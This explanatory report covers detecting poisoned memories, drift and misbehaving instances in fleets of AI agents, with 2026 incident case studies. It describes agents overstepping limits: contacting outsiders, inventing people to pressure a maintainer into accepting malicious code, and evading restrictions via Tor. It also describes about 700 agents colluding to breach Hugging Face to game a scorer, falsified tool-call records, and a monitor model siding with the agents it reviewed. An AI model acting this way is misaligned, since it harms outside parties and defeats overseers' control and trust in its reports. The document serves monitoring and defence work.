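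Probes about the right subject can still miss a trigger that depends on a particular name or phrase, like those in *MemPoison*. The retailer could use old tickets as probes, but if the trigger appears in one task out of 2,000, a random set of 20 tickets would include it 1% of the time, and a set of 100 about 5%. The retailer would need almost 6,000 different tickets for a 95% chance of including it. Asking the same 100 questions 25 times each measures the agents' answers more precisely, as in the map of agents described earlier, but doesn't make the questions more likely to include the trigger.

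If the trigger is in the probe and all twenty agents have the planted memory, they will all give the same bad answer. The retailer would then have to compare their answers with those of a copy that has an empty memory and no access to the shared store.

### Inspecting the memories

Reading an agent's memory can uncover a planted note before anything triggers it, but planted notes are hard to tell from genuine ones. *MemShield* (Deshmukh, Das and Kiran, 2026), presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, starts with information about the notes rather than their contents. When a question brings up several notes, the detector checks whether the same source wrote them, whether they arrived close together, and whether they have the same context tag, such as a session name.

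In one example, someone asks whether a vegan could eat a Reuben sandwich, which contains meat. The agent retrieves four notes. One source wrote three of them within four seconds in a single session, answering yes in each. The fourth is a genuine definition from another source. The detector scores this set 0.91, above the threshold of 0.78, and flags it without calling a language model.

If the first check finds nothing, a language model estimates how likely each note is to be malicious, and the detector compares the highest estimate with a second threshold. Deshmukh and colleagues calibrate this threshold on N sets of notes known to be clean, so that the chance of flagging another clean set is at most

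α + 1/(N + 1)

With a target α of 5% and 30 clean sets, the limit is 8.2%. The guarantee covers only this second check and assumes that future clean notes resemble those used for calibration. Calibration also shows when a judge is useless. One model rated so many clean notes as almost certainly malicious that its threshold rose to 1, so it could no longer flag anything.

Across 48 test settings, the full detector found 99% of the poisoned sets, while the language model alone found 38%. The first check alone also found 99%, so the language model added little in these tests. The detector also flagged 9.6% of clean sets. If the retailer's agents look up notes once per task, or 2,000 times a day, about 190 clean look-ups would raise a false alarm each day. Staff couldn't review that many, but the system could automatically set the suspect notes aside and let the agent continue without them.

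An attacker who varied the sources, times and tags together reduced detection to 47%. Deshmukh and colleagues also exclude single-note attacks, because the detector works by finding links between notes. It therefore can't find one false note in agent 14's memory that takes effect only on a rare trigger.

Other detectors examine what a note contains. *MEMSAD* (2026) checks each entry as the agent saves it, which takes about two milliseconds. But to calibrate it for one well-known trigger attack, the retailer would need examples of triggered requests, which it is unlikely to have. *MemForm* (2026) compares five defences on one model. The best, A-MemGuard, lowered the attacks' success rate by only 8.2 percentage points on average. Most of that reduction came from one type of attack, whose success rate fell from 56.8% to 21.4%, while the rate for another type rose slightly. Ahad and colleagues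 found that A-MemGuard caught 7 of 14 false policies but also blocked 8 of 10 genuine ones.

Recording where each note came from has worked better. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) uses a note's origin to limit which actions the note can authorise. For the retailer, a note taken from a customer's e-mail might inform a reply but could never add a recipient. In tests on eight models, no attack succeeded and every legitimate action went through. A defence that scored the notes' contents failed in 68% of attacks that disguised a note's origin, for example by passing it through a summary. Ahad and colleagues tested a simpler method that labels uploaded documents as external and removes certain instructions from them. It blocked 107 of 110 attacks, but they concede that an agent's summary of a false policy can lose the label. Both teams tested their own designs, and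 neither method requires knowing the trigger.

### Comparing memories between agents

The retailer can also extract and compare the standing instructions its agents have stored about recipients, payments and permissions. Comparing all the stored text would be useless, because most of agent 14's notes concern customers that no other agent has dealt with. If agent 14 has a note to copy all invoices to an outside address and none of the other nineteen has anything like it, the retailer can spot the note even if the trigger has never occurred. The note may still be genuine, so the retailer would have to find the ticket it came from.

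*Memory Poisoning Propagation and Repair Mechanism in Multi-Agent Collaborative Environments* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, tests an automated version on simulated robots that share memories. The system rates each new memory by how well it fits the agent's earlier memories, how steadily that agent has behaved over its last 100 tasks, and whether the memory conflicts with what is already known. It then isolates or rewrites suspicious memories. The system had an AUROC of 0.94, the rate of misbehaviour fell from 15.6% to 2.3%, and the spread of poisoned memories between agents fell by 78.1%. About one memory in eighteen was poisoned, which is probably far more than the retailer would face, and the robots' memories were more uniform than notes about customers.

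Agreement between agents' memories is weak evidence that the memories are true. If twenty agents have read the same false policy, they will all have matching notes about it, and a system that accepts whatever most agents remember will accept the policy. The retailer should count those notes as one source and check that source against its approved documents. It should also keep dated copies of each agent's memory, so that when it finds a false note in agent 14, it can look up the day the note first appeared, what agent 14 was reading then, and which other agents read the same thing.

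## Deployed AI services in which only some instances changed

Companies that serve language models to the public run many copies of the same model, and several have described periods when some copies began to behave differently by accident. These reports mostly concern servers rather than agents, and none involves an attacker. But unlike the experiments with planted attacks, they show what happens when nobody knows beforehand that some copies have changed.

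### Anthropic's three faults in 2025

The most detailed account is Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). Anthropic runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and aims for equally good answers on all three. Customers reach the models directly or through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Three faults overlapped in August and September 2025.

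The first fault to appear was in routing. Anthropic had set up some servers for an upcoming version of Claude Sonnet 4 that could read a million tokens at once. From 5 August, 0.8% of ordinary Sonnet 4 requests went to those servers by mistake and got worse answers. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change sent more short requests there, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. On Amazon's cloud, the share never exceeded 0.18%.

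The problem affected some users much more than others because the routing was "sticky". Once a request had reached a wrong server, the follow-ups tended to go to the same server. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

On 25 August, a wrong setting on the TPU servers began to corrupt some answers. The models occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into a reply to an English question, or an obvious syntax error into code. The problem lasted four days for two models and nine days for a third.

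In the same week, Anthropic deployed new code for choosing the next word. The new code removed a workaround from December 2024 that had been hiding a bug in the TPU compiler. Because of the bug, a shortcut for finding the most probable words sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together). Anthropic confirmed the fault in one model and suspected it in two others.

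Users started complaining in early August, but at first Anthropic couldn't tell the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August and deployed a routing fix on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began. *Model output quality* (2025), its public log of the incident, reported on 12 September that the company had dealt with all the causes it had found.

### Why overall quality measures missed the faults

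Anthropic already ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, and tested changes on small canary groups before releasing them widely. It says the evaluations didn't detect the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. It also says it had relied too heavily on noisy measures. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, so the complaints together looked like random degradation.

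An average across all servers can hide a drop in performance on some of them. Suppose the model completes 80% of test tasks on ordinary servers and 60% on the wrong ones. These rates are invented, since Anthropic doesn't say how much worse the misrouted answers were. The table gives the number of tasks needed on each side of a comparison for the difference to average three standard deviations.

| Comparison | Success rates | Tasks needed on each side |
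|---|---|---|
| Whole service, before and after 0.8% of requests go astray | 80% and 79.84% | 1.1 million |
| Whole service, before and after 16% go astray | 80% and 76.8% | 3,000 |
| Ordinary servers and wrong servers, at the same time | 80% and 60% | 90 |

The fault is equally bad in all three rows. In the first two, the sound servers dilute it.

### What a server-by-server comparison would have shown

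Anthropic hasn't published such a comparison for those weeks, so this is inference from its account. For the routing fault, the result would have depended on which servers counted as peers. The long-context servers probably had much the same set-up, so comparing them only with one another would not have revealed the fault. Comparing them with ordinary servers on the same short requests should have revealed the gap, but engineers had little reason to do this because the long-context servers weren't supposed to receive short requests. The comparison also wouldn't have shown that customers' requests were going to the wrong servers. Detecting that required a log of which server answered each request, or test questions that took the same route as customers' requests. Anthropic now plans to run its quality evaluations continuously on the live systems, partly to catch errors of this kind.

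If the wrong setting had reached all the TPU servers, they would have behaved like one another but differently from the GPUs and Trainium chips. Counting unexpected characters would have been a more sensitive test than a quality score, because a properly working server almost never produces Thai characters in response to an English question. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

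The word-choice fault would have been the hardest to find this way. It depended on which operations ran before and after it and on whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time. A server tested alone at a quiet hour might have answered every question correctly.

If one of agent 14's long conversations had kept going to the wrong server, the retailer would have seen agent 14 get worse while the other nineteen carried on as before. That looks like poisoned memory, but the retailer would have found nothing wrong with the agent's memory, settings or tools. To tell the two apart, the retailer could restart the agent with the same memory and give it the same tickets several times. If the trouble disappears, the server is a more likely cause than the memory.

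### Later accounts from OpenAI and Anthropic

After complaints about Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the Codex team ran the same evaluations on each type of hardware in use. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that some older hardware performed slightly worse and that the team removed it. A statistical model of user retention gave this finding some support. The report doesn't give the size of the gap, and the team found no single large cause for the complaints. A separate bug, which made the model switch languages in the middle of an answer, affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

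The team also changed the feedback command so that engineers could trace a complaint to the exact hardware involved. It removed more than 60 feature flags, which turn new code on or off. Each flag is another way two sessions can differ, so removing them makes the remaining differences easier to explain.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, is closer to the retailer's situation because the faults were in the software around the model. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default amount of reasoning from high to medium. On 26 March, it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from any session idle for over an hour. A bug made this happen on every later turn, so the agent kept working but increasingly forgot why it had made its earlier choices. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction limiting text between tool calls to 25 words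 and final answers to 100. Together with other changes to the instructions, this made the agent's coding worse. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April, after one evaluation in a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop.

Each change affected different users at different times, and together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Neither internal use nor evaluations reproduced the problems at first. The idle-session bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests, and took more than a week to find.

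Anthropic says the servers and the direct connection to the model were unaffected, so comparing servers would not have revealed the problem. Comparing sessions that had paused for an hour with those that hadn't might have revealed it. In the retailer's fleet, the agents with the quietest queues would have become forgetful first, even though all twenty ran identical software. This is also an inference. The same pattern appears when all twenty agents share planted data but only one has triggered it.

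*Core dump epidemiology* (Bronson, 2026) describes how OpenAI engineers used records from a whole fleet to add to what they had learned from individual crashes. The crashes were in a search system behind ChatGPT, and the investigation did not concern the model's answers. The engineers first spent days on individual crashes and ruled out faulty hardware, because the crashes occurred in several regions and on several types of machine. They then used a script to classify every crash from the previous year and found two groups. One was spread across many clusters and came from an 18-year-old bug in a widely used software library. The other came from one region, had a clear start date and never occurred on machines that had been running for a long time.

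Engineers traced the second group to a single physical computer. It had been hard to spot because several virtual machines, none of them faulty, had run on it at different times. Weeks of stress tests on the computer failed to reproduce the error, but the crashes stopped when the engineers took it out of service. The retailer could similarly miss a faulty machine that several agents used in turn if it grouped its records only by agent.

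### Whether the same model name means the same behaviour

A retailer that rents its model can test the model's answers even though it can't inspect the provider's servers. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) asked whether companies offering Meta's Llama models were serving the versions Meta had published. A provider may store a model's numerical weights less precisely to save money, add a hidden watermark to its text or train it further, possibly without telling anyone.

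Their method is a two-sample test. An auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy, collects several answers from each, and measures how alike the answers are. The measure of similarity can be very simple: line up two answers and count the positions at which they have the same token. Let R be the average similarity between two answers from the trusted copy, S the average between two answers from the service, and B the average between one answer from each. The distance between the two sources is

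R + S − 2B

If the service runs the same model in the same way, all three averages should be equal apart from chance, so the distance is about zero. If instead two answers from the copy match in 12 places on average, two from the service match in 20, and mixed pairs match in 13, the distance is 6, and the high value of S shows that the service's answers are more alike than the copy's. To find out how large a distance could arise by chance, the auditor either repeatedly draws two sets of answers from the trusted copy and compares them, or shuffles the answers as in the permutation tests described earlier.

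Gao and colleagues deliberately changed models, and the test detected the changes in a median of 77.4% of trials at a false positive rate of 5%, using 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each. It was much worse at distinguishing a model run with 32-bit numbers from one run with 16-bit numbers. Further training was easier to detect than they expected. Even when they trained a model further only on code, the test could detect the difference in its continuations of Wikipedia articles. A shared probe about one subject can therefore sometimes reveal a change made for another, at least when the model itself has changed.

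In the summer of 2024, researchers tested 31 endpoints, each of them one model at one provider. Eleven differed from Meta's published models: four at Perplexity, three at Amazon, two at Groq, and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The true number may have been higher, because the researchers had to compare characters instead of tokens, a weaker test, and they accepted either of two levels of precision as correct.

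One Perplexity endpoint was about as far from the published model as another company's model was. In one example, three of its continuations of a text about a book gave the same publisher and year, while the published model's continuations varied. The distance was only moderately related to the difference in accuracy on programming problems, so a different model isn't necessarily a worse one. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the providers that passed every test. The paper discloses this and says that no provider saw the results before publication.

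Gao and colleagues also measured the distances between providers, which is a peer comparison. For the two Llama models with 70 billion parameters, Amazon's versions were the furthest from the rest. Such a comparison would be useful for models whose developers don't publish them, because outsiders have no trusted copy to test against, but it would not show which provider was right.

### Audits since 2025

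Later researchers have mostly tried to make such audits more efficient and harder to evade. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out that a dishonest provider could recognise unusual test questions and send only those to the genuine model. It proposes a test in which, according to *DiFR* (2025), the auditor ranks one answer per prompt from the service against about 100 from a local copy of the model. If the two models are the same, every rank should be equally likely. The test needs few questions to the service, but the auditor must be able to run the model.

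Other methods compare a service with its own earlier behavior. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* reports hourly checks of 189 endpoints from ten providers over more than four months. The checks found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints from seven providers. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs the model's output but not its probabilities, and that costs about a thirtieth as much as comparable methods. The paper demonstrates it on 131 endpoints from 34 providers.

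*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a monitoring system that detected large differences in stability between providers of the same named model, and also within single providers. Two of the retailer's agents could therefore behave differently even if their settings list the same model name.

Services can differ even when the model is the same. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied requests made in the last three months of 2025 through AI Ping, a service they run. Providers of the same models had fairly similar list prices but differed in speed, in how much text they accepted and in how they reported errors. For one model, choosing among providers raised the average speed by about 90% over going directly to the developer. The study didn't test whether the answers were equally good. If half the retailer's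 agents used one provider and half another, the choice of provider alone might explain differences in time per ticket or in the number of repeated calls, so the two halves should form separate peer groups for those measures.

For agents, testing the choice of tool may work better than testing the wording of replies. *AgentProv* (2026) argues that services built for agents often return only the action to take, and that a provider's hidden instructions change the wording of replies. Models also differ in which tools they prefer when several would do the job. The retailer could give agents 13 and 14 the same ticket twenty times, with two equally good tools for looking up an order, and compare how often each agent picks each one.

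A match wouldn't rule out a fault. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) distinguishes claims about a model's family, its exact version, the endpoint and the route of a single request, and notes that evidence for one doesn't establish the others. In the Anthropic case, customers had the right model and endpoint, and only the route was wrong.

### Checking tools against a trusted earlier copy

An agent's tools can change too. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checks whether a tool still responds as it did when the operator approved it. The paper studies tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to software. At approval, the system sends the tool up to 512 test inputs and stores the responses, after removing details that always vary, such as timestamps. Later it secretly picks some of the same inputs, sends them again and measures how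 far the new responses differ from the stored ones, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1.

They also tested 16 published tool servers, with 59 tools between them. They held each server at an exact version and repeated the same inputs eleven times over eleven weeks. Seven tools changed by more than their normal variation, although every recorded version stayed the same. None of the changes appeared malicious. The last column of the table is inference.

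| Tools | What happened | Would one agent differ from its peers? |
|---|---|---|
| Three weather tools | The weather data changed | No, all agents would use the same live data |
| An Amazon documentation tool | The distance rose from 0.10 after a day to 1.00 by day 55, for an unknown reason | No, if all agents use the same remote service |
| Two file tools and one demonstration tool | Error messages changed after a reinstallation, and the distance jumped to between 0.80 and 1.00 | Yes, if the agents installed the tool at different times |

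The last row shows why pinning a version isn't enough. The tools depended on another library whose version nobody had pinned, and reinstalling the tools brought in a release of that library with different error messages. Chen and colleagues hadn't kept a full list of the installed software, so they can't say which release it replaced.

Seeing a change in the records is easier than deciding automatically that it is too large. When Chen and colleagues applied one of their acceptance rules to the final week's data, it refused only three of the seven changed tools. The rule accepts a tool if its distance is no more than

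s + √(ln(2/δ) / 2m)

where s is the tool's normal variation, m is the number of test inputs, and δ is the accepted chance of error, here 5%. With 512 inputs, the second term is 0.06, and with 32 it is 0.24. With only one it is 1.36, which is more than the maximum distance, so the tool can never fail. Three of the four changed tools that passed had just one stored input. The fourth varied so much normally that its limit was also too high.

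In another experiment, they secretly replaced four tool servers with altered versions and gave an agent 16 tasks. Without checks, 93 of 1,476 tool calls returned wrong values, affecting 15 tasks. With the full set of test inputs, 20 of 1,159 calls returned wrong values, affecting nine tasks, and the system refused 102 calls. It raised no false alarms when the servers were genuine. The benchmark's own scoring counted every task as a success, even when the agent had received wrong values.

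The remaining errors came from two tools that passed every check. One calculates a property of a matrix that the agent created earlier. The test inputs named matrices that didn't exist, so the genuine and altered versions both returned a "not found" message. The other converts units in batches, but the generator could produce only seven inputs for it, and none used a conversion that had changed. The retailer might do better by giving two agents a complete task, such as creating a matrix and then calculating with it, and comparing the results.

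Checking responses also can't detect side effects that don't appear in them. The tampered postmark-mcp package reported success while secretly copying the e-mail, so ProbeID would probably have accepted it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add that if someone tampered with a tool before the operator approved it, the check would treat the bad behaviour as correct.

### Three ways to find configuration drift

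Configuration drift can be anything from a missed update to a wrong default setting. The retailer can look for it by comparing agent 14's behaviour with that of its peers or a trusted copy, or by comparing the agent's settings directly with the approved ones.

Comparing agents' behaviour with that of their peers reveals the effects of drift, even when the cause is a setting that nobody thought to record, but it doesn't identify the setting. Comparing the settings themselves shows which one is responsible, often before it has caused any harm, but also turns up differences that don't matter. This works best when the retailer has a record of what each setting should be. Without one, the retailer can compare settings across its agents, as PeerPressure did with office computers. Comparing an agent with a trusted copy shows whether its behaviour has moved away from what the retailer approved, even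 if every agent has changed in the same way, but only on the tasks that the retailer tries.

The published faults make a useful test of the three methods. Nobody ran all these comparisons at the time, so the table is inference.

| Fault | Comparison with peers | Trusted copy | Comparison of settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Works if it includes both types of server | Works if the tests take the customers' route | Finds it in the routing rules, not on the servers |
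| Wrong setting on TPU servers | Works against other hardware | Works with enough answers | Finds the cause |
| Lower default reasoning | Fails if all agents use the default | Works if the copy keeps the old level | Finds it if the record names the level |
| Reasoning cleared after an idle hour | Works if only some agents have been idle | Works if the test includes the pause | Fails, because the fault is in the code |
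| Library changed by reinstallation | Works if only some agents have reinstalled | Works if the test causes an error | Finds it if the record includes every library |

Only comparison with a trusted copy could have caught all five faults, and only under the conditions listed. The methods also take different amounts of effort. The retailer can compare files every night with almost no effort. Using a trusted copy requires test tasks, and someone has to keep the copy from updating along with the agents it checks. Peer comparison uses records the retailer already collects, so it can run all the time and show where to look more closely.

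Suppose six of the twenty agents missed an update and still have an old e-mail tool. Peer comparison may show that those six retry failed messages more often. The retailer can then compare settings to find what the six share and the other fourteen lack. If it updates the tool on one of the six and that agent's retries fall to the level of the fourteen, the old version was very probably the cause.

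If all twenty agents have the old tool, comparing their behaviour and settings won't reveal it. Checking their past records won't either if they have had it from the start. The retailer then needs a trusted copy with the right version, or a record of which version it meant to install. That record must contain actual values. In the Claude Code case, a settings file containing only "default" would have looked the same on 3 March and 5 March, even though the default amount of reasoning had dropped from high to medium.

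## Incidents of 2026: a few deviating runs, and hundreds of agents acting together

The faults in those services were in servers, settings and tools. In July 2026, two organisations testing AI models found that agents had taken unauthorised actions, although no attacker had tampered with them. At the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), ten of 122 runs deviated. At OpenAI, about 700 agents took part in one attack. Neither organisation has published a peer comparison, so the scores below are inferences from their published counts.

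### Ten runs out of 122

AISI sets agents cybersecurity challenges on simulated networks to test what a model can do. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations outside the simulation. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

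All 19 actions came from ten runs, or 8% of the total. Suppose AISI had recorded, for each run, whether the agent posted anything online or contacted anybody. If a share p of a group does something, and each agent's score is its distance from the group's mean in standard deviations, the agents that did it score

√((1 − p)/p)

and the others score −√(p/(1 − p)). With ten runs out of 122, a deviating run scores 3.3, just over the threshold of 3 used in the earlier examples. Once a tenth of the group or more takes part, no participant can score above 3 on a yes-or-no measure. The number of connections to the internet would have been a worse measure, because the agents had permission to download tools.

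The runs were also not close peers. They used seven models and two simulated networks, and in some of them a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. AISI attributes 17 of the actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two to a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so the other nine deviating runs must have used Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs that deviated | Share |
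|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

Comparing Mythos 5 runs only with one another makes the peers more alike, but it lowers a deviating run's score from 3.3 to 1.9. If all nine deviating runs were on one of the two networks, and that network had half the Mythos 5 runs, about 41% of its Mythos 5 runs would have deviated and the score would be 1.2. AISI's summary doesn't give that split, so the 1.2 is only an illustration. The tendency seems to belong to the model, so closer peers make the fault harder to see here, although they usually make it easier. An operator would have learned more by comparing the Mythos 5 runs as a group with the runs of the other models.

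The runs also weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used these. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to a single sustained line of activity by one agent, so some of the ten runs may have deviated only because an earlier one had.

AISI discovered all this on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour. This alarm works like a fixed rule and doesn't require comparing agents with their peers. But the agents had been active since 25 July, and the one that set off the alarm was using Tor to get round restrictions on GitHub, the site that hosted the software project. A rule against opening accounts or posting messages would probably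 have raised the alarm sooner. AISI hadn't told the agents to avoid these actions, and explains that the need to do so hadn't been clear with models trained to behave well.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Earlier the same month, OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must use one specified flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string. Each agent was supposed to work alone. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, sent investigators to OpenAI for six days. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of those agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents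 also ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

The agents were mostly trying to pass the test. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its programs can't be broken through the specified flaw. Agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to fool the automated scorer and hoped to find clues in Hugging Face's private data.

The 700 attackers made up 58% of the agents on the board, but at most 3.5% of all the agents OpenAI was running. The exact total is secret, though "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000. The table applies the formula above to four possible peer groups.

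| Peer group | Share attacking | Score of an attacker | Score of an abstainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agents in the test, if there were 20,000 | 3.5% | 5.3 | −0.2 |
| Agents on the board, just before the attack took off | About 20% | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| All agents that ever used the board | 58% | 0.8 | −1.2 |
| The 533 agents already on the board when the attack began | 90% | 0.3 | −3.0 |

In the last row, the agents that abstained are the outliers. METR describes one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and did not take part. Comparing those 533 agents with one another would have flagged that agent and cleared the attackers. Any peer baseline fails this way once more than half of the agents are faulty.

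The first row looks much better but is the least certain, because METR's data cover only agents that used the board, and nobody has published what the rest were doing. METR also sampled nearly 19 million other entries that agents had left in the same part of OpenAI's systems, and estimated that over 90% were related to cheating on cyber tests. If cheating was that common, a broad measure such as "unusual use of internal systems" might not have separated the attackers from the rest. A narrow measure, such as attempts to log in to Hugging Face, would have worked better, but someone would have had to choose it in advance.

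METR's counts are estimates too, because the investigators relied on language models to sort about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Some of the 90% may have taken part only briefly.

### Whether the first attackers stood out

On the morning of 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and shared them. Early the next day, the same agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. After another agent confirmed this, the share of agents taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%, and by that afternoon most of the traffic on the board was about the attack.

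An operator who checked the agents once a day would therefore have had one chance, perhaps two, to catch the attackers while they were a small minority. Waiting for a second alarm, which spares the retailer many false alerts, would have failed here because the attackers were the norm by the second day. Even when attackers made up 20% of the agents, an attacker's score would be 2.0, which is below the threshold.

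The early attackers were also hard to distinguish from the agents around them, which had been sharing ways to cheat since 8 July. They would have stood out only on a measure specific to Hugging Face.

Agents that organised the others stood out much more. METR estimates that one of them sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active, which is more than 100 times an equal share among 1,200 agents. So even when taking part has become normal, an operator can still look for agents that take part far more than the rest. However, that agent wasn't a main coordinator of the attack on Hugging Face, and others became more active as it did less, so stopping it might have changed little.

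Any such count also depends on accurate records. METR found at least 96 transcripts with falsified tool calls, in which the recorded command or its output differed from what had happened. All the cases it found were small tests, but they support the earlier advice to collect some records from outside the agent.

### An earlier baseline, another fleet or a fixed rule

An agent in a test like this starts with no history, although some of these agents had budgets large enough to run for many days. OpenAI could have compared the agents with those in earlier runs, but the result would have depended on which runs it chose. OpenAI says that agents in training had begun leaving one another notes by 12 May, and that some had reached the internet without permission by 26 May. An internal team noticed both around that time. In late June, agents in an earlier ExploitGym run were also using a message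 board, so a baseline taken from that run would have made the July board look normal.

A baseline from April would presumably have been clean, but the research model behind most of the attack was trained while the first boards existed, so the baseline would have come from an earlier version or a different model. OpenAI would have seen a large change and had to work out how much of it was due to the new model.

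A second fleet of the same model, given the same impossible tasks and access to the same board, would probably have joined in too, and then comparing the two would not have helped. OpenAI could instead have run a few copies that no other agent could reach. These might still have tried to cheat, since the agent that started the main board was probing OpenAI's systems before it had exchanged any messages. But they couldn't have picked up stolen credentials from the board, so the difference between their behavior and the other agents' would have shown how much the agents were getting from one another.

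Comparing the agents with a fixed rule would have been simplest. Each agent was supposed to work alone, so the first message from one to another was already a violation, however many agents later did the same. The main board dates from the evening of 8 July, more than two days before the attack took off on the morning of 11 July, so a rule against messages could have stopped the test in time. OpenAI also maintains that the guardrails in its public products would have detected the attack as unsafe. METR didn't test that, but thinks the misuse filters, which were off for the test, would likely have blocked many of the agents' actions.

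An alarm still needs somebody to act on it, so better statistics would not have helped much with a warning that OpenAI's staff had already read and set aside. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to agents scanning its research network. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, found that the agents were using a message board, and advised that the test didn't have to stop. On 4 July, the agents' traffic brought down the internal service that hosted the board. OpenAI closed the holes it had found, replaced the service and resumed testing on 7 July. A new board appeared the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July,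 a week after Hugging Face had shut them out.

### Why copies of one model fail alike

Peer comparison works best when faults are independent. Suppose each of the retailer's twenty agents misbehaves on 5% of days. If they do so independently, the chance that ten or more misbehave on a given day is about one in 90 million. Now suppose that on one day in twenty, something they share gives each agent an 80% chance of misbehaving, and on other days the chance is 1%. Each agent still misbehaves on about 5% of days, but at least half of them now misbehave on the same day about once every twenty days. An operator who knows only how often individual agents misbehave can't tell which case applies.

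The two incidents give rough measurements of how correlated such failures are among agents running the same model. At AISI, if one Mythos 5 run deviated, the chance that another random Mythos 5 run had too was 8 in 42 (19%), compared with 1 in 79 for a random run from the other models. At OpenAI, the research model accounted for about 95% of the attackers and GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest. METR's largest set of transcripts from the board had 1,074 from the research model and 122 from Sol. If the attacker and transcript figures are comparable, roughly 60% of the research model's agents on the board joined the attack, compared with 30% of Sol's. Contact between agents affected both incidents, so these numbers don't isolate the effect of the model.

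The agents resembled each other partly because they were copies of a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Copies also tend to have the same ideas. METR found that two agents seem to have independently invented personal mailboxes on the board, about five hours apart. Agents often understood messages so terse that METR's investigators could hardly follow them, perhaps because the writer and the reader were the same model working on similar tasks.

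The shared task mattered at least as much. METR had language models examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The models found an interest in the scorer in 97 and an interest in solutions or other agents' attempts in 89. Only 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping their peers. (METR didn't check these labels closely.) After reading the ExploitGym paper, the agents also shared the mistaken belief that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a secret string obtained in the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face largely to get round this check, which OpenAI's version didn't include. Within hours of starting the board, agents had worked out how to calculate the string for any task, and they could have submitted it and passed.

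Once the agents were in contact, they acted together on a tendency they already shared. Hundreds of them received credentials and methods that only a few had found, and the contact also seems to have weakened their scruples. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." These agents spread working tools for a break-in, whereas those in the simulations described earlier spread a phrase or an opinion.

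The same resemblance can affect the monitor. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although Sol agents had taken part in the attack. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless description. Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive, and a second Sol reviewer suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the other agents on the board had approved the submission. METR saw no sign that Sol was lying, but couldn't rule it out. If the retailer uses a language model to review agent 14's conduct, a model from a different developer than agent 14's would be a better choice.
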